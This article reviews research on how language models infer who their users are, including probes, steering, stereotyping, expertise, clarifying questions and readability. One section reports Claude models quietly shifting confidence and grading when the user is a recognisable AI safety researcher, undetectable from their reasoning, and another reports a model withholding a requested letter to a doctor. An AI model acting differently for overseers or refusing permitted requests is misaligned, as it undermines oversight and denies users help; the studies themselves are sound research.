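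When asked about travel to Hawaii, the unsteered model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it to treat the user as having low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. An assistant might reasonably mention cheaper options first to someone on a tight budget, but the same flights exist whatever the traveller's income.

Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings during a chat, and 19 people tried it. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were correct 78 percent of the time on average. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have scored at least 82 percent, because all 19 participants had degrees, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. The readings were also less accurate for women than for men (59 percent against 70, averaged over all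 turns). In one chat, the model kept suggesting dresses to a man who had not mentioned his gender, and the dashboard showed him as female. This incident is more persuasive than the averages because the reading, though wrong about the man, seems to have correctly identified what was affecting the replies.

### What the wording alone gives away

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how well a classifier could do on the same conversations with no access to the model, using only counts of short sequences of words and letters.

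| Trait | Chen and colleagues' probe | Wording-only classifier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% (97–99%) |
| Gender | 94% | 92% (89–94%) |
| Education | 96% | 97% (96–98%) |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% (95–98%) |

Every probe's accuracy falls within the interval for the simple classifier. The classifier did about as well when it saw only the user's turns, so the clues were in what the imaginary users wrote. But when Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations by the Llama model, accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's habits rather than clues about the users.

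Chen and colleagues argued that their probes were not simply picking up the wording of the conversation, because accuracy rose in the deeper layers. But each probe read the activations at a single token, and deeper layers have had more chances to gather information from the rest of the conversation into that token. Accuracy would therefore be expected to rise with depth even if the probes were only picking up the wording.

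Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies neither establish a user model nor rule one out. The chatbots had instructions to make each trait show, so the traits are easy to identify from the text alone, which leaves almost no room for any probe to do better. Garg did not reexamine the steering results, which still show that moving the model's activations in a direction associated with wealth can change what it writes. But those results do not show whether an ordinary conversation ever moves the activations far enough in that direction to have the same effect.

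### A user vector that can be read and written

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a four-step method to try to recover what the model itself answers when asked about the user. This avoids part of the problem, since the answer doesn't have to be true.

1. After a conversation *c*, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about a trait *a* of the user, such as income. They vary the wording and the order of the options and average the results. This gives *b*, the model's probability for each possible answer.
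2. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads the conversation. A matrix *A* compresses its activations *h*_T at one layer into a much shorter user vector, *v* = *A* *h*_T. The vector has 128 numbers, a thirty-second of the original.
3. A second copy, the student, sees only the multiple-choice question. Another matrix, *B*, adds the user vector to its activations, replacing *h*_S with *h*_S + *B* *v*. The student then gives its own probabilities, *b̂*.
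4. Training changes only *A* and *B*. It minimises the average, over conversations and traits, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ *b* log(*b*/*b̂*), a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero when they agree exactly.

The student is never given the conversation, so anything it gets right about this particular user must come from the 128 numbers. The researchers trained the matrices on 13 traits, using about 27,000 real chatbot conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts.

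To edit the vector for gender, for example, they take its average over users the model labels female, subtract its average over users the model labels male, and add the difference through *B*. In Llama-3.1-8B, these edits flipped 78 percent of the model's answers about the targeted trait. The same technique on the raw activations flipped 21 percent, and a random vector flipped 13 percent. The edits also flipped 37 percent of the answers about the other twelve traits, so changing the user's gender could easily alter the model's answers about income or mood. The advantage over editing the raw activations was smaller in the other two models, at 23 and 13 percentage points.

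The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because *B* was trained to change answers to the same kind of multiple-choice question used in the test, while steering on raw activations involved no such training. For ordinary writing, the paper gives examples, such as a story whose protagonist changes and a different film recommendation, but counts of how often everyday replies change would be more convincing. Holmov and colleagues also found that the intent a model infers affects whether it refuses a request.

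Their most useful result for judging other research is that probes trained on stated cues did much worse on natural conversations. They built 15,000 prompts that each began with a statement about the user, followed by an unrelated task, and trained probes on the activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, these probes had an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and where 1 is perfect) of 0.99 on similar prompts but 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. The natural conversations were labelled with the model's own multiple-choice answers, which are noisy, but the noise was the same for both sets of probes and cannot explain the gap between them. A probe trained on sentences like "I am a woman" may mostly detect that someone has made that statement.

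A multiple-choice question can also produce an opinion that was not there before. If you ask someone whether a caller sounded rich or poor, they will usually pick one, even if they had not considered it before. Holmov and colleagues take the user vector from activations that precede the question, so the information behind the answer was already present, but the model might not have used it if nobody had asked.

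### The default user

The user vectors for different conversations are very similar. Their average cosine similarity to the central vector is between 0.89 and 0.92, where 1 means pointing in exactly the same direction. In all three models, the researchers' probes classified this central vector as a user who was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. Only "benign" had high confidence, at 0.98.

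This is an average over a particular collection of conversations, not a model's starting estimate of who the user is. Holmov and colleagues attribute it partly to WildChat, the source of their real chats. Conversations from a Brazilian school or a Lagos clinic would have a different average.

A single question with no personal details comes closer to testing what a model assumes about a stranger. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 such questions and told them to infer each writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education. The models could answer that they didn't know. For "What should I know before going on a cruise?", one response described the writer as female because she was planning ahead, white because of who tends to take cruises, and also well-off, urban and educated.

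Across all the questions, most models that guessed tended to guess that the author was male, white, well-off, urban and educated. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. In a follow-up analysis of 210 questions for which GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed a gender, 157 of the guesses were male. Instructing the models to abstain when there was no evidence removed nearly all the guesses about gender and race, though some models still guessed that the author was highly educated.

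These models guessed because they were prompted to. A model that guesses "urban" may only reflect the fact that most people in many countries live in towns, and it may not assume this when it answers an ordinary question about cruises. Panda and colleagues looked for a hidden effect by comparing each model's normal reply with one written for a man and one written for a woman. In all three models they analysed, the normal reply was slightly closer in meaning to the version for the gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 Mini guessed that the user was male, the average distance was 0.93 to the version for a man and 0.96 to the version for a woman.

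That difference has at least two explanations. The model may have assumed, without saying so, that the user was a man. Or, when told that a woman was asking about cybersecurity, it may have added a remark about women in the field, which alone would make that reply less like the normal one. A better test would examine what each reply added or left out.

### Stereotypes against stated facts

The topics a user asks about can change what a model infers about them, even after they have said who they are. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested this with 14,000 simulated conversations. In each one, a user gave an introduction, with or without a demographic detail, and then asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics were either neutral or stereotypically associated with some group. The researchers used probes to read the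 user's inferred group from the internal representations of three fairly small open models, and also examined what the models wrote.

When the user had not mentioned race, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian at the end of 98.8 percent of conversations on stereotypically Asian topics and 7.4 percent of neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero. Asking a model what it has inferred about the user is a poor way to find out, because the models almost never named the stereotyped group when the user asked a direct question such as "What is my race?" Less direct requests revealed more. After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, when asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

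The models inferred a trait more accurately when users stated it, but they still made mistakes. When users gave their gender and then discussed interests associated with a different one, the probe on Llama read the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. Gemma's written answers to indirect questions also mentioned the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often. If a man says he is a man and then asks about clothing design, his statement is sufficient evidence of his gender, and the hobby should not outweigh it.

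The exact percentages may be unreliable. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on introductions that stated a trait, and Holmov and colleagues used a similar method to train the probes that fell to 0.43. Gemma's probe readings also became more random over the neutral conversations. The K-pop story and the changes in Gemma's answers are stronger evidence because they do not depend on a probe.

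The researchers then tried to correct the models by steering them. Steering towards the user's stated group worked well for all three. When the user had stated nothing, steering towards "no information" mostly failed, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions. It may be easier to make a model use a stated fact about the user than to stop it from assuming one.

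### How much the user seems to know

A question's topic is poor evidence of someone's gender but can be decent evidence of what they know. Expertise is also the trait that should make the biggest difference to an explanation of why ibuprofen and ramipril are a bad combination. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for it in the activations of three small open models. They wrote one set of sentences in the voice of an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another in the voice of a beginner. They then subtracted the average activations:

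*e* = mean(*h* over expert sentences) − mean(*h* over novice sentences)

For any context *C*, the expertise score is the length of the last token's activations along this direction:

*E*(*C*) = *h* · *e* / ‖*e*‖

To check that the direction affects replies, the researchers added multiples of *e* to the activations while Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B answered work-related questions. Pushing towards expertise raised the reading level of the answers, measured with two standard readability formulas, and pushing the other way lowered it. The size of the change varied by occupation. For nearly all of the 20 occupations, the score was also higher when the user claimed to work in the field of the question than when the user was from an unrelated field.

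Gender, race and income also affected the expertise score, although none of them is evidence of competence. The question stayed the same in these tests, and only a closing phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman" changed. The reading level of the replies changed with income, but hardly at all with gender or race.

Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of a model's outputs miss biases that remain inside it. Their hiring experiment partly supports this. Steering along *e* raised Gemma-2-2B's rate of recommending candidates from 49.6 percent to 74.6 percent or lowered it to 24.8 percent, so the direction can affect decisions. Without steering, however, hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender. The demographic shifts may have been too small to affect the decisions, or something else in the model may have offset them.

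It is also unclear how far the score measures perceived competence. In Gemma-2-9B, users who called themselves low-income, Black or Hispanic scored high, the reverse of the usual stereotype. In Llama-3-8B, rejected job candidates often scored higher than accepted ones. The phrase "low income" may have some component along *e* for reasons unrelated to ability. On the other hand, reading level is a crude measure of how a model treats people, since two answers can have equally long sentences even if only one explains the mechanism.

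### One trait, different cues

If a model had a single stable picture of the user, it should not matter much how it learned a fact about them. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models and more than ten million replies. The study conveyed age, gender or race through six cues: a name in the system prompt or in the user's message, an explicit statement in either of those places, and earlier conversations written by real people or by a language model. The models then answered questions on subjects such as health, law, salaries and politics.

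Replies under the different cues correlated strongly, between 0.91 and 0.96. Most of that agreement probably comes from the questions themselves, since anyone who describes a heart attack should be told to see a doctor. Differences between groups depended more on the cue. Across 24 combinations of task and trait, names in the system prompt produced a significant difference in only one, while explicit statements by the user produced one in 20. Conversations by real people, the most natural cue, produced differences in nine. In seven of those nine, no other cue produced exactly the same differences.

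A name is weaker evidence of a user's identity than an explicit statement, so a smaller effect from names is not a fault. Differences in the direction of the effect are harder to excuse. Earlier conversations often led to lower scores for White users and higher scores for Black users, while explicit statements did the opposite on two of the tasks. A model that inferred the same identity from both, only with different confidence, would not produce that pattern. The topics of the earlier conversations may explain part of it, because the researchers did not control them.

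Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats an explicit statement as a request to take the trait into account, and does not link a name or writing style to the same internal representation. The drop from 0.99 to 0.43 in Holmov and colleagues' probes fits this explanation. When users stated their age, older users were advised to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often. This advice could be sensible, but the difference did not appear when users revealed their age only in other ways.

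A smaller study by Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors*, suggests something similar. The researchers generated 1,000 conversations about careers, each based on a known user profile. Models then answered 18 survey questions about values at work, once after reading the profile and once after reading the conversation. The researchers measured the distance between the two sets of answers and divided it by the same distance for profiles and conversations from different people. A ratio of 1 means that the user's own conversation matched the profile no better than a stranger's did.

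| Model | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.978 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.926 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.922 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.896 |

The researchers credit QwQ-32B's result to its training in step-by-step reasoning, since its reasoning kept returning to the user's details. It was the only reasoning model in the test. Even for QwQ-32B, the right conversation brought the answers only about 10 percent closer than the wrong one. The measure is also crude because it compares how often each option number came up over the whole survey, so two sets of answers could count as a perfect match even if they differed on most of the questions.

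### Recognising a particular person

Some assistants receive cues that the user never typed into the chat. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can put the e-mail address of the user's account in the model's context, which may also include folder names and memory files. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested what happens when these details point to someone who appears in the model's training data. Their 280 user identities consisted of 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 other celebrities and 70 members of the general public. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity. In one, the model estimated its chance of solving a hard problem.

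Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 responded slightly differently to well-known AI people than to the general public. With the well-known people, Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said, and it estimated its chance of solving a problem 1.5 points lower. Sonnet 4.6 graded answers about a tenth of a point lower out of ten. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer accounts for part of the effect. The largest shifts were mostly for safety researchers. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5 points. In a further test of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to her than to ordinary users.

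Most of these shifts are too small for a user to notice. But they change the substance of the answers, and a model's chance of solving a problem does not depend on who is asking. The researchers think it unlikely that any company deliberately trained this behavior, and they do not know why it happens.

In the main experiment, the models' written reasoning referred to a recognisable user in fewer than 1 percent of trials, although only summaries of the reasoning were available for Sonnet. Some older models mentioned the user's identity more often. GLM-4.6 did so in 64 percent of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 percent, compared with less than 3 percent for the newest GPT and Claude models in the comparison. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among the recent models, at 63 percent. The shifts in behaviour did not shrink as these mentions became rarer, so a developer who checks only the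 written reasoning of the newer GPT and Claude models would usually miss them.

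## What to do with an uncertain guess about the audience

An assistant that is unsure about its user can assume its best guess is right, write something that suits several kinds of reader, or ask. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how serious each mistake would be.

### Assume, hedge or ask

The following example uses invented penalties. A user asks about ibuprofen and ramipril, and the assistant doesn't know whether the user is a novice or an expert. Unexplained jargon has a penalty of 10 for a novice and 0 for an expert. Defining every term has a penalty of 0 for a novice and 2 for an expert, who wastes time reading the definitions. Asking a question has a penalty of 1 for either user, and the answer tells the assistant which the user is. If *p* is the probability that the user is a novice, the expected penalty is 10*p* for jargon, 2(1 − *p*) for definitions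 and 1 for a question.

| Chance that the user is a novice | Unexplained jargon | Definitions | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Jargon is best when *p* is below 0.1, and definitions are best when it is above 0.5. In between, the assistant should ask. An assistant that is 85 percent sure it is talking to an expert (*p* = 0.15) should therefore still ask, because using jargon with a non-expert is a much worse mistake than defining terms an expert already knows.

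More generally, let *M* be the penalty for confusing a novice, *D* the penalty for boring an expert and *q* the penalty for asking a question. Asking is best when *q*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *q*/*D*. If *q* is more than *MD*/(*M* + *D*), about 1.67 in this example, asking is never best. The assistant should then use jargon when *p* is below one in six and definitions when it is above.

What the assistant should do depends on the stakes as well as on how unsure it is. If a misunderstanding could put the user in hospital, *M* might be 100, and the assistant should ask as soon as the chance of a novice passes 1 percent. The upper limit for asking stays at 50 percent, because it depends only on how much definitions annoy experts. If the user is asking about the plot of a film, *M* might be 1. Asking is then never worthwhile, and the assistant can use jargon until it is two-thirds sure that the user is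 a novice.

The example assumes that a question always gets a useful answer, but some people will ignore it, and others will say they know a term when they don't. When *p* is one in six, asking is worthwhile only if it gets a useful answer more than 60 percent of the time. However, one answer can also improve many replies. If it settles the matter for five equally uncertain replies, asking is best for any *p* between 0.02 and 0.9, unless the user's next message would have revealed the answer.

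The assistant can avoid having to ask by hedging, which here means using the technical term and explaining it in a few words. Suppose this gives a loss of 0.5 for an expert and 1 for a novice. Hedging then has a lower expected loss than asking whenever there is any chance that the user is an expert, and it is the best of the four options when *p* is between about 0.05 and 0.6. Questions are therefore most useful when no single reply can serve everyone. A short explanation can cover a gap in vocabulary, but the assistant would still need to ask whether the user has kidney disease, because that would change the advice.

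### The rational speech act model

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed a more general model of the speaker's choice in 2012. In the *rational speech act* model, a speaker chooses words by working out how a listener would interpret them. The probability that the speaker uses an utterance *u* to express a meaning *m* is

*S*(*u* | *m*) ∝ exp(α[log *L*(*m* | *u*) − *C*(*u*)])

Here *L*(*m* | *u*) is the probability that the listener recovers the meaning from the words, and *C*(*u*) is the cost of saying them. The speaker chooses at random when α is zero and almost always picks the best option when α is large.

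If the speaker doesn't know what type of listener, *t*, is present, the natural extension is to average over the possible types:

*S*(*u* | *m*) ∝ exp(α[Σ *P*(*t*) log *L*_t(*m* | *u*) − *C*(*u*)])

Suppose an assistant can write either "NSAIDs" or "ibuprofen, naproxen and similar painkillers". An expert understands both. A novice always understands the longer phrase but has a 10 percent chance of understanding the abbreviation. The longer phrase carries a penalty of 0.5 for its extra words. It becomes the better choice once the chance that the reader is a novice passes about 22 percent. If that chance is 50 percent, the assistant uses the longer phrase 66 percent of the time when α is 1 and 93 percent of the time when α is 4.

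The logarithm makes this speaker extremely cautious about words the listener might have no chance of understanding. If a novice had no chance of understanding "NSAIDs", the average would be minus infinity, so the speaker would never use the word while there was any chance that the listener was a novice. But the speaker is not cautious enough when a misunderstanding could do harm, because the formula treats a misunderstood drug warning as no worse than a misunderstood film plot. Adding penalties like those in the first example would fix both problems.

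The speaker also needs to estimate what each type of listener knows. In *Production of Referring Expressions for an Unknown Audience*, Kutlak, van Deemter and Mellish (2016) built a program that describes famous people to unknown readers. It estimates how likely readers are to know each fact about a person and how well the fact distinguishes that person from others, and it has a separate rule for when to stop adding facts. Readers identified more people correctly from its descriptions than from those of an older algorithm, which in practice took facts from a database and treated them all as known to the reader.

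### How well people do it

Psychologists disagree about how closely real speakers resemble these ideal ones. Most of Clark and Murphy's evidence was about listeners. In another of their experiments, people took "do a Napoleon for the camera" to mean tucking a hand inside the coat. But they could interpret "do a Nancy King to the salad" only after hearing a suitable story about Nancy King, whom the experimenters had invented. This shows that listeners rely on common ground, but not that speakers check it before they talk.

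Keysar and Horton (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, asked speakers to describe an object, such as a triangle, to a partner. There was also a smaller triangle, which either both people or only the speaker could see (the University of Edinburgh's *Common Ground*, part of an online course in pragmatics, explains the design). Calling the target "the big triangle" makes sense only if the partner can see the small one too. With unlimited time, speakers said "big" only when the partner could see both triangles. Under time pressure, they stopped taking the partner's view into account. Keysar and Horton concluded that people first plan a sentence without considering the listener, then check it and correct it if they can. Galati and Brennan (2010) describe a rival view, in which speakers weigh many constraints together as they plan, so the listener's needs can matter from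 the start.

Trying harder doesn't always help. In a 2012 experiment that the Edinburgh course describes, researchers offered speakers points or cash for keeping the hidden object secret, and the speakers gave it away more often. In *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication*, speakers who were made explicitly aware of what their partners could and couldn't see still revealed private information just as much, even though the task was easy.

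Critics reply that these experiments put people in odd situations. Kutlak and colleagues describe a dispute over one experiment, in which Wu and Keysar taught people made-up names for strange shapes. The speakers often used the names with partners who could not have known them, which looked like a failure to consider the listener. Heller and colleagues reexamined the experiment and found that speakers tended to do this when the partner had enough other information to identify the shape. They argued that the speakers were teaching the names. If so, the speakers were hedging, much as an assistant does when it uses a technical term and explains it.

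Hidden triangles are also unlike most real misunderstandings, which more often come from differences in vocabulary, according to *Pragmatics partially segregated from Theory of Mind*. In *When did you stop speaking to yourself?*, Arvidsson, Pagmar and Uddén (2022) compared how 29 children aged 11 and 12 and 29 adolescents aged 15 and 16 adapted to a listener's general knowledge. Both groups made similar assumptions about what their listeners knew, but the younger group didn't consistently act on them. An accurate guess about a listener is therefore not enough to produce a suitable sentence, for people or for language models.

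Ferreira (2019), in *A Mechanistic Framework for Explaining Audience Design in Language Production*, proposes that speakers adapt well to facts they know before they start a sentence, such as that the listener is a child. They adapt badly when the problem lies in the words themselves, because they don't have the words until they have planned the sentence. In one experiment, speakers described pictures that sometimes included both a flying bat and a baseball bat. They were only slightly less likely to call the animal a "bat" when the baseball bat was also there. But speakers with a real listener gave more detail in every condition, such as "the animal bat with its wings open", than speakers who were told to imagine one. They responded to the risk of confusion by saying more in general, rather than by adding detail specifically where it was needed.

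This suggests that an assistant could have an advantage over a hurried speaker, because it can draft a reply, look for words the user may not know, and revise the draft before the user sees it.

### Whether models ask useful questions

To ask a good question, a model has to identify which facts about the user matter. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who may want technical terms when she is studying for an exam and plain language when she is having a medical emergency. Her level of education is the same in both cases, so asking about it would not show which she wants. Asking "Do you want the mechanism, or just what to do?" would be more useful and would reveal less about her.

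The researchers attached simulated users to problems from ten existing benchmarks, ranging from competition mathematics to social reasoning. Each user had a set of preferences relevant to the problem, with weights *w* that added up to 1. A judge model gave each reply a score *g* for how well it met each preference, and the total score was Σ *w* *g*. The 21 models answered under three conditions: with no information about the user, after a chance to ask up to five questions, and with all the preferences supplied.

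In 61 of 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29 percent), replies written after the model asked about the user's preferences suited the user less well than generic replies. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and asking more correlated with a better fit (*r* = 0.445). Accuracy was 65.2 percent when the models had no information about preferences, 60.1 percent when they asked, and 61.8 percent when they were given the preferences, so most of the loss came from trying to follow them.

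Li and colleagues conclude that the models asked too little, but the benchmark doesn't penalize questions, so it can't show how many are worth asking. When the researchers forced models to ask more, their answers fit users' preferences better on social problems but worse on mathematics and science. The preferences are also open to doubt, because language models decided which ones were relevant to each problem. Checked against the majority view of three human annotators, those decisions were only 61.5 percent accurate on a task where guessing would score about 50. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, are well behind current ones. The most worrying result is the fall in the accuracy of the models' answers, because a user's taste in explanations shouldn't change whether the answer is right.

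Giving a model more information about a user can make it less likely to ask questions. Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, gave five models 30 requests for advice from ten invented people. In some conditions the system prompt included a short summary of the person, as an assistant's memory might. In others it included a list of areas such as health, deadlines, dependents and past attempts, with missing information marked "unknown". A judge model scored the replies. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4, including usefulness after a second turn in which it received answers to its questions.

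| Prompt | Replies with invented details | Relevant unknowns mentioned | Harmful advice | Usefulness, first reply (1–5) | Usefulness, second reply (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0% | 2.55 | 4.7% | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| List of unknowns | 0.0% | 5.80 | 1.0% | 3.24 | 3.51 |
| Memory | 3.7% | 2.18 | 2.0% | 3.72 | 3.61 |
| Memory and list | 2.3% | 4.24 | 0.7% | 3.57 | 3.67 |

With memory alone, all five models mentioned fewer unknowns than with no information, and they invented details in 3.7 to 11.7 percent of replies, up from at most 1 percent. Having a few facts seems to have led them to make up the rest. But memory also reduced harmful advice in every model and made the first reply more useful, so the results don't support leaving it out. Adding the list kept most of these benefits and reduced the invented details.

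It is less clear that the questions were worth the extra turn. Litvak and Liu point out that the prompt with both memory and the list overtook memory alone in usefulness on the second reply, by 3.67 to 3.61. But the immediate reply with memory alone was the most useful overall, at 3.72. Counting unknowns also favors a prompt that lists them.

One of Litvak and Liu's examples shows how a question can become a refusal. A 67-year-old man in remission from prostate cancer has decided to stop getting recommended vaccines and asks for a letter telling his doctor. With memory alone, Claude Sonnet 4 mentioned the cancer and wrote the letter. With the list added, it withheld the letter and first asked whether he had talked to his oncologist. They count this as safer and more useful. The question is a good one, but he had asked for a letter to a doctor, who could raise the same concern. The assistant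 could have asked it and written the letter in the same reply.

### Letting readers set the level

Another option is to let the reader correct the guess. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026), 16 people, mostly from research and STEM backgrounds, explored unfamiliar scientific topics using a chat interface with a five-step complexity slider. Thirteen liked the flexibility. Seven participants typed the level they wanted when they used an ordinary chat interface.

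In the earlier example, a slider makes a wrong guess less harmful. If moving it carries a penalty of 0.5 for a novice, who does so as soon as the jargon appears, the assistant can start with a guess and never needs to ask a question, which carries a penalty of 1. But this only works if the reader notices the problem. Someone who meets an unknown word will probably move the slider, but someone who has misunderstood a familiar-looking word has no reason to. A slider for a drug warning should therefore still start at the safe setting. An assistant without a slider can get some of the same benefit by stating its assumption, as OpenAI's Model Spec recommends.

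The slider also has to work as labeled. Panigrahi and August had five models write answers to 98 scientific questions at five levels, from "college student" to "senior researcher". They measured jargon as the share of words not on a list of 3,000 familiar words. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, increased jargon at every step for 46 percent of the questions, and GPT-5.1 did so for 5 percent. Both did better than chance, since five levels in random order would rise at every step less than 1 percent of the time. But a user who moves the slider up and gets simpler words will soon stop trusting it.

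Some of the failures come from the choice of levels. A postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher need nearly the same explanation, and most models did worst on the last steps. When the levels ran from "child" to "expert", the best score rose to 80 percent. Ten of the 16 participants also said the levels should be more distinct, so three well-separated settings might work better than five.

### Which inferences users accept

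Users may object to a guess even when it is right. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories, and the participants rated 215 inferences. The researchers' own software generated these inferences, so they show what a company could infer about its users, not what ChatGPT had inferred.

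Participants were mostly comfortable with the inferences, rating them 4.0 out of 5 on average, and considered 77 percent of them accurate. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising had the lowest average comfort rating, 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected. People seem to mind an inference less when they can see how the system reached it.

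Participants rated 23 of the 166 accurate inferences as not useful for the system to know. One, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Others objected that the software had inferred a fact about them from a single task, such as an interest in acting from a brainstorming session for a course.

Comfort also varied with who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company improving future conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. Each recipient came with its own purpose, so the ratings can't separate the effect of the recipient from that of the purpose. Participants were much more comfortable with the company using inferences about their interests (4.17) than about their relationships (3.11). The sample was small and unusually familiar with AI, so the order of these averages matters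 more than their exact values.

Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict who could use accurate ones, and have some expire when the task was over. A single switch that turns memory off can't do all of this. If an assistant guesses that a user is a beginner, it could show the user that guess and the messages it was based on, and let the user change it. Expiry is especially important for guesses about knowledge, since a pharmacy student who needed definitions in September may not need them by June.

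### Guessing a user's age

Age prediction, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in January 2026, is a case where a company acts on an uncertain guess without asking first. At launch, the system estimated whether a user was under 18 from the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day it was active and how its use changed over time. If the system judged that the user was probably a minor, ChatGPT restricted material such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. It also defaulted to the safer version when OpenAI was not confident about a user's age. An adult the system had misjudged could check the account settings and restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

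This default follows the same logic as defining terms for a possible novice. If exposing a child to harmful material is much worse than restricting an adult, the company should apply the restrictions even when the user is more likely to be an adult. This can restrict many adults by mistake. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the system catches 90 of them but also flags 5 percent of the adults. It would restrict 135 people, and 45 of them, a third, would be adults.

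Correcting the guess is also harder than moving a slider. An adult has to give a photograph of their face to another company to fix a mistake they didn't make, and some will prefer to live with the restrictions. A low number of appeals would therefore be poor evidence that the system rarely misjudges adults.

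## Fitting difficulty and register to the reader

An assistant that has guessed its reader correctly should still fit the difficulty to what the reader can follow and the register to the situation. "Patients must not take ibuprofen with this medicine" is formal but easy. "It knocks out your prostaglandins, so the afferent arteriole clamps down" is chatty, but few people without medical training could follow it. The pharmacy student might want that sentence in a revision chat, but a formal explanation of the same mechanism in an essay.

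### Readability formulas

Researchers usually measure difficulty with a formula. The most common is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" A high school student might find "Sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules" easier to understand, while a physics graduate might prefer "Selective scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of wavelength". The first answer has 7 words and 11 syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × 11/7 − 15.59 = 5.7. The table adds two invented sentences for comparison.

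| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules | 7 | 11 | 5.7 |
| Selective scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of wavelength | 11 | 21 | 11.2 |
| Blue light scatters more than red light when it hits air | 11 | 12 | 1.6 |
| The sky is blue since *I* goes as *k* to the fourth | 12 | 12 | 0.9 |

The formula ranks the first two sentences sensibly. The last sentence states the same law as the second in a physicist's shorthand, where *I* is the intensity of the scattered light and *k* rises as the wavelength falls, but it gets a first-grade score because every word has one syllable.

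The third sentence is easier than the first and explains more, since the first doesn't mention colour. Anyone who asks why the sky is blue needs to learn that blue light scatters more than red. The wording can change with the reader, but an explanation at any level has to include that fact.

The formula is meant for longer passages, and its scores for single sentences are unstable. Even for longer passages, it doesn't account for what the reader knows, and adding a helpful definition can raise the grade. "NSAIDs can raise your blood pressure" has a grade of 2.5, counting "NSAIDs" as two syllables. "NSAIDs, a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen, can raise your blood pressure" has a grade of 8.5, although far more people would understand it.

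The formula also doesn't account for the kind of explanation a reader wants. Joshi and colleagues distinguish explanations of how something happens from explanations of what it is for. For example, plants shed pollen because the tips of their anthers dry out, but also in order to reproduce. Young children often favour explanations of purpose. Yet the paper's example of the purpose ("to facilitate reproduction") has a grade of about 16, while its example of the mechanism has a grade of about 10.

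The Dale–Chall score replaces syllable counts with the share of words that are not on a list of words familiar to fourth-graders. This is closer to measuring what people know, but the list is the same for every reader.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of how easy 60 summaries of scientific papers were to read. Flesch–Kincaid was the most popular formula in the research they surveyed, but its correlation with the ratings was only 0.16. Dale–Chall had the highest correlation, at 0.37. Readers gave one summary 4.05 out of 5, while most of the formulas placed it at college level or harder. The summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explained that this is a very serious lung disease.

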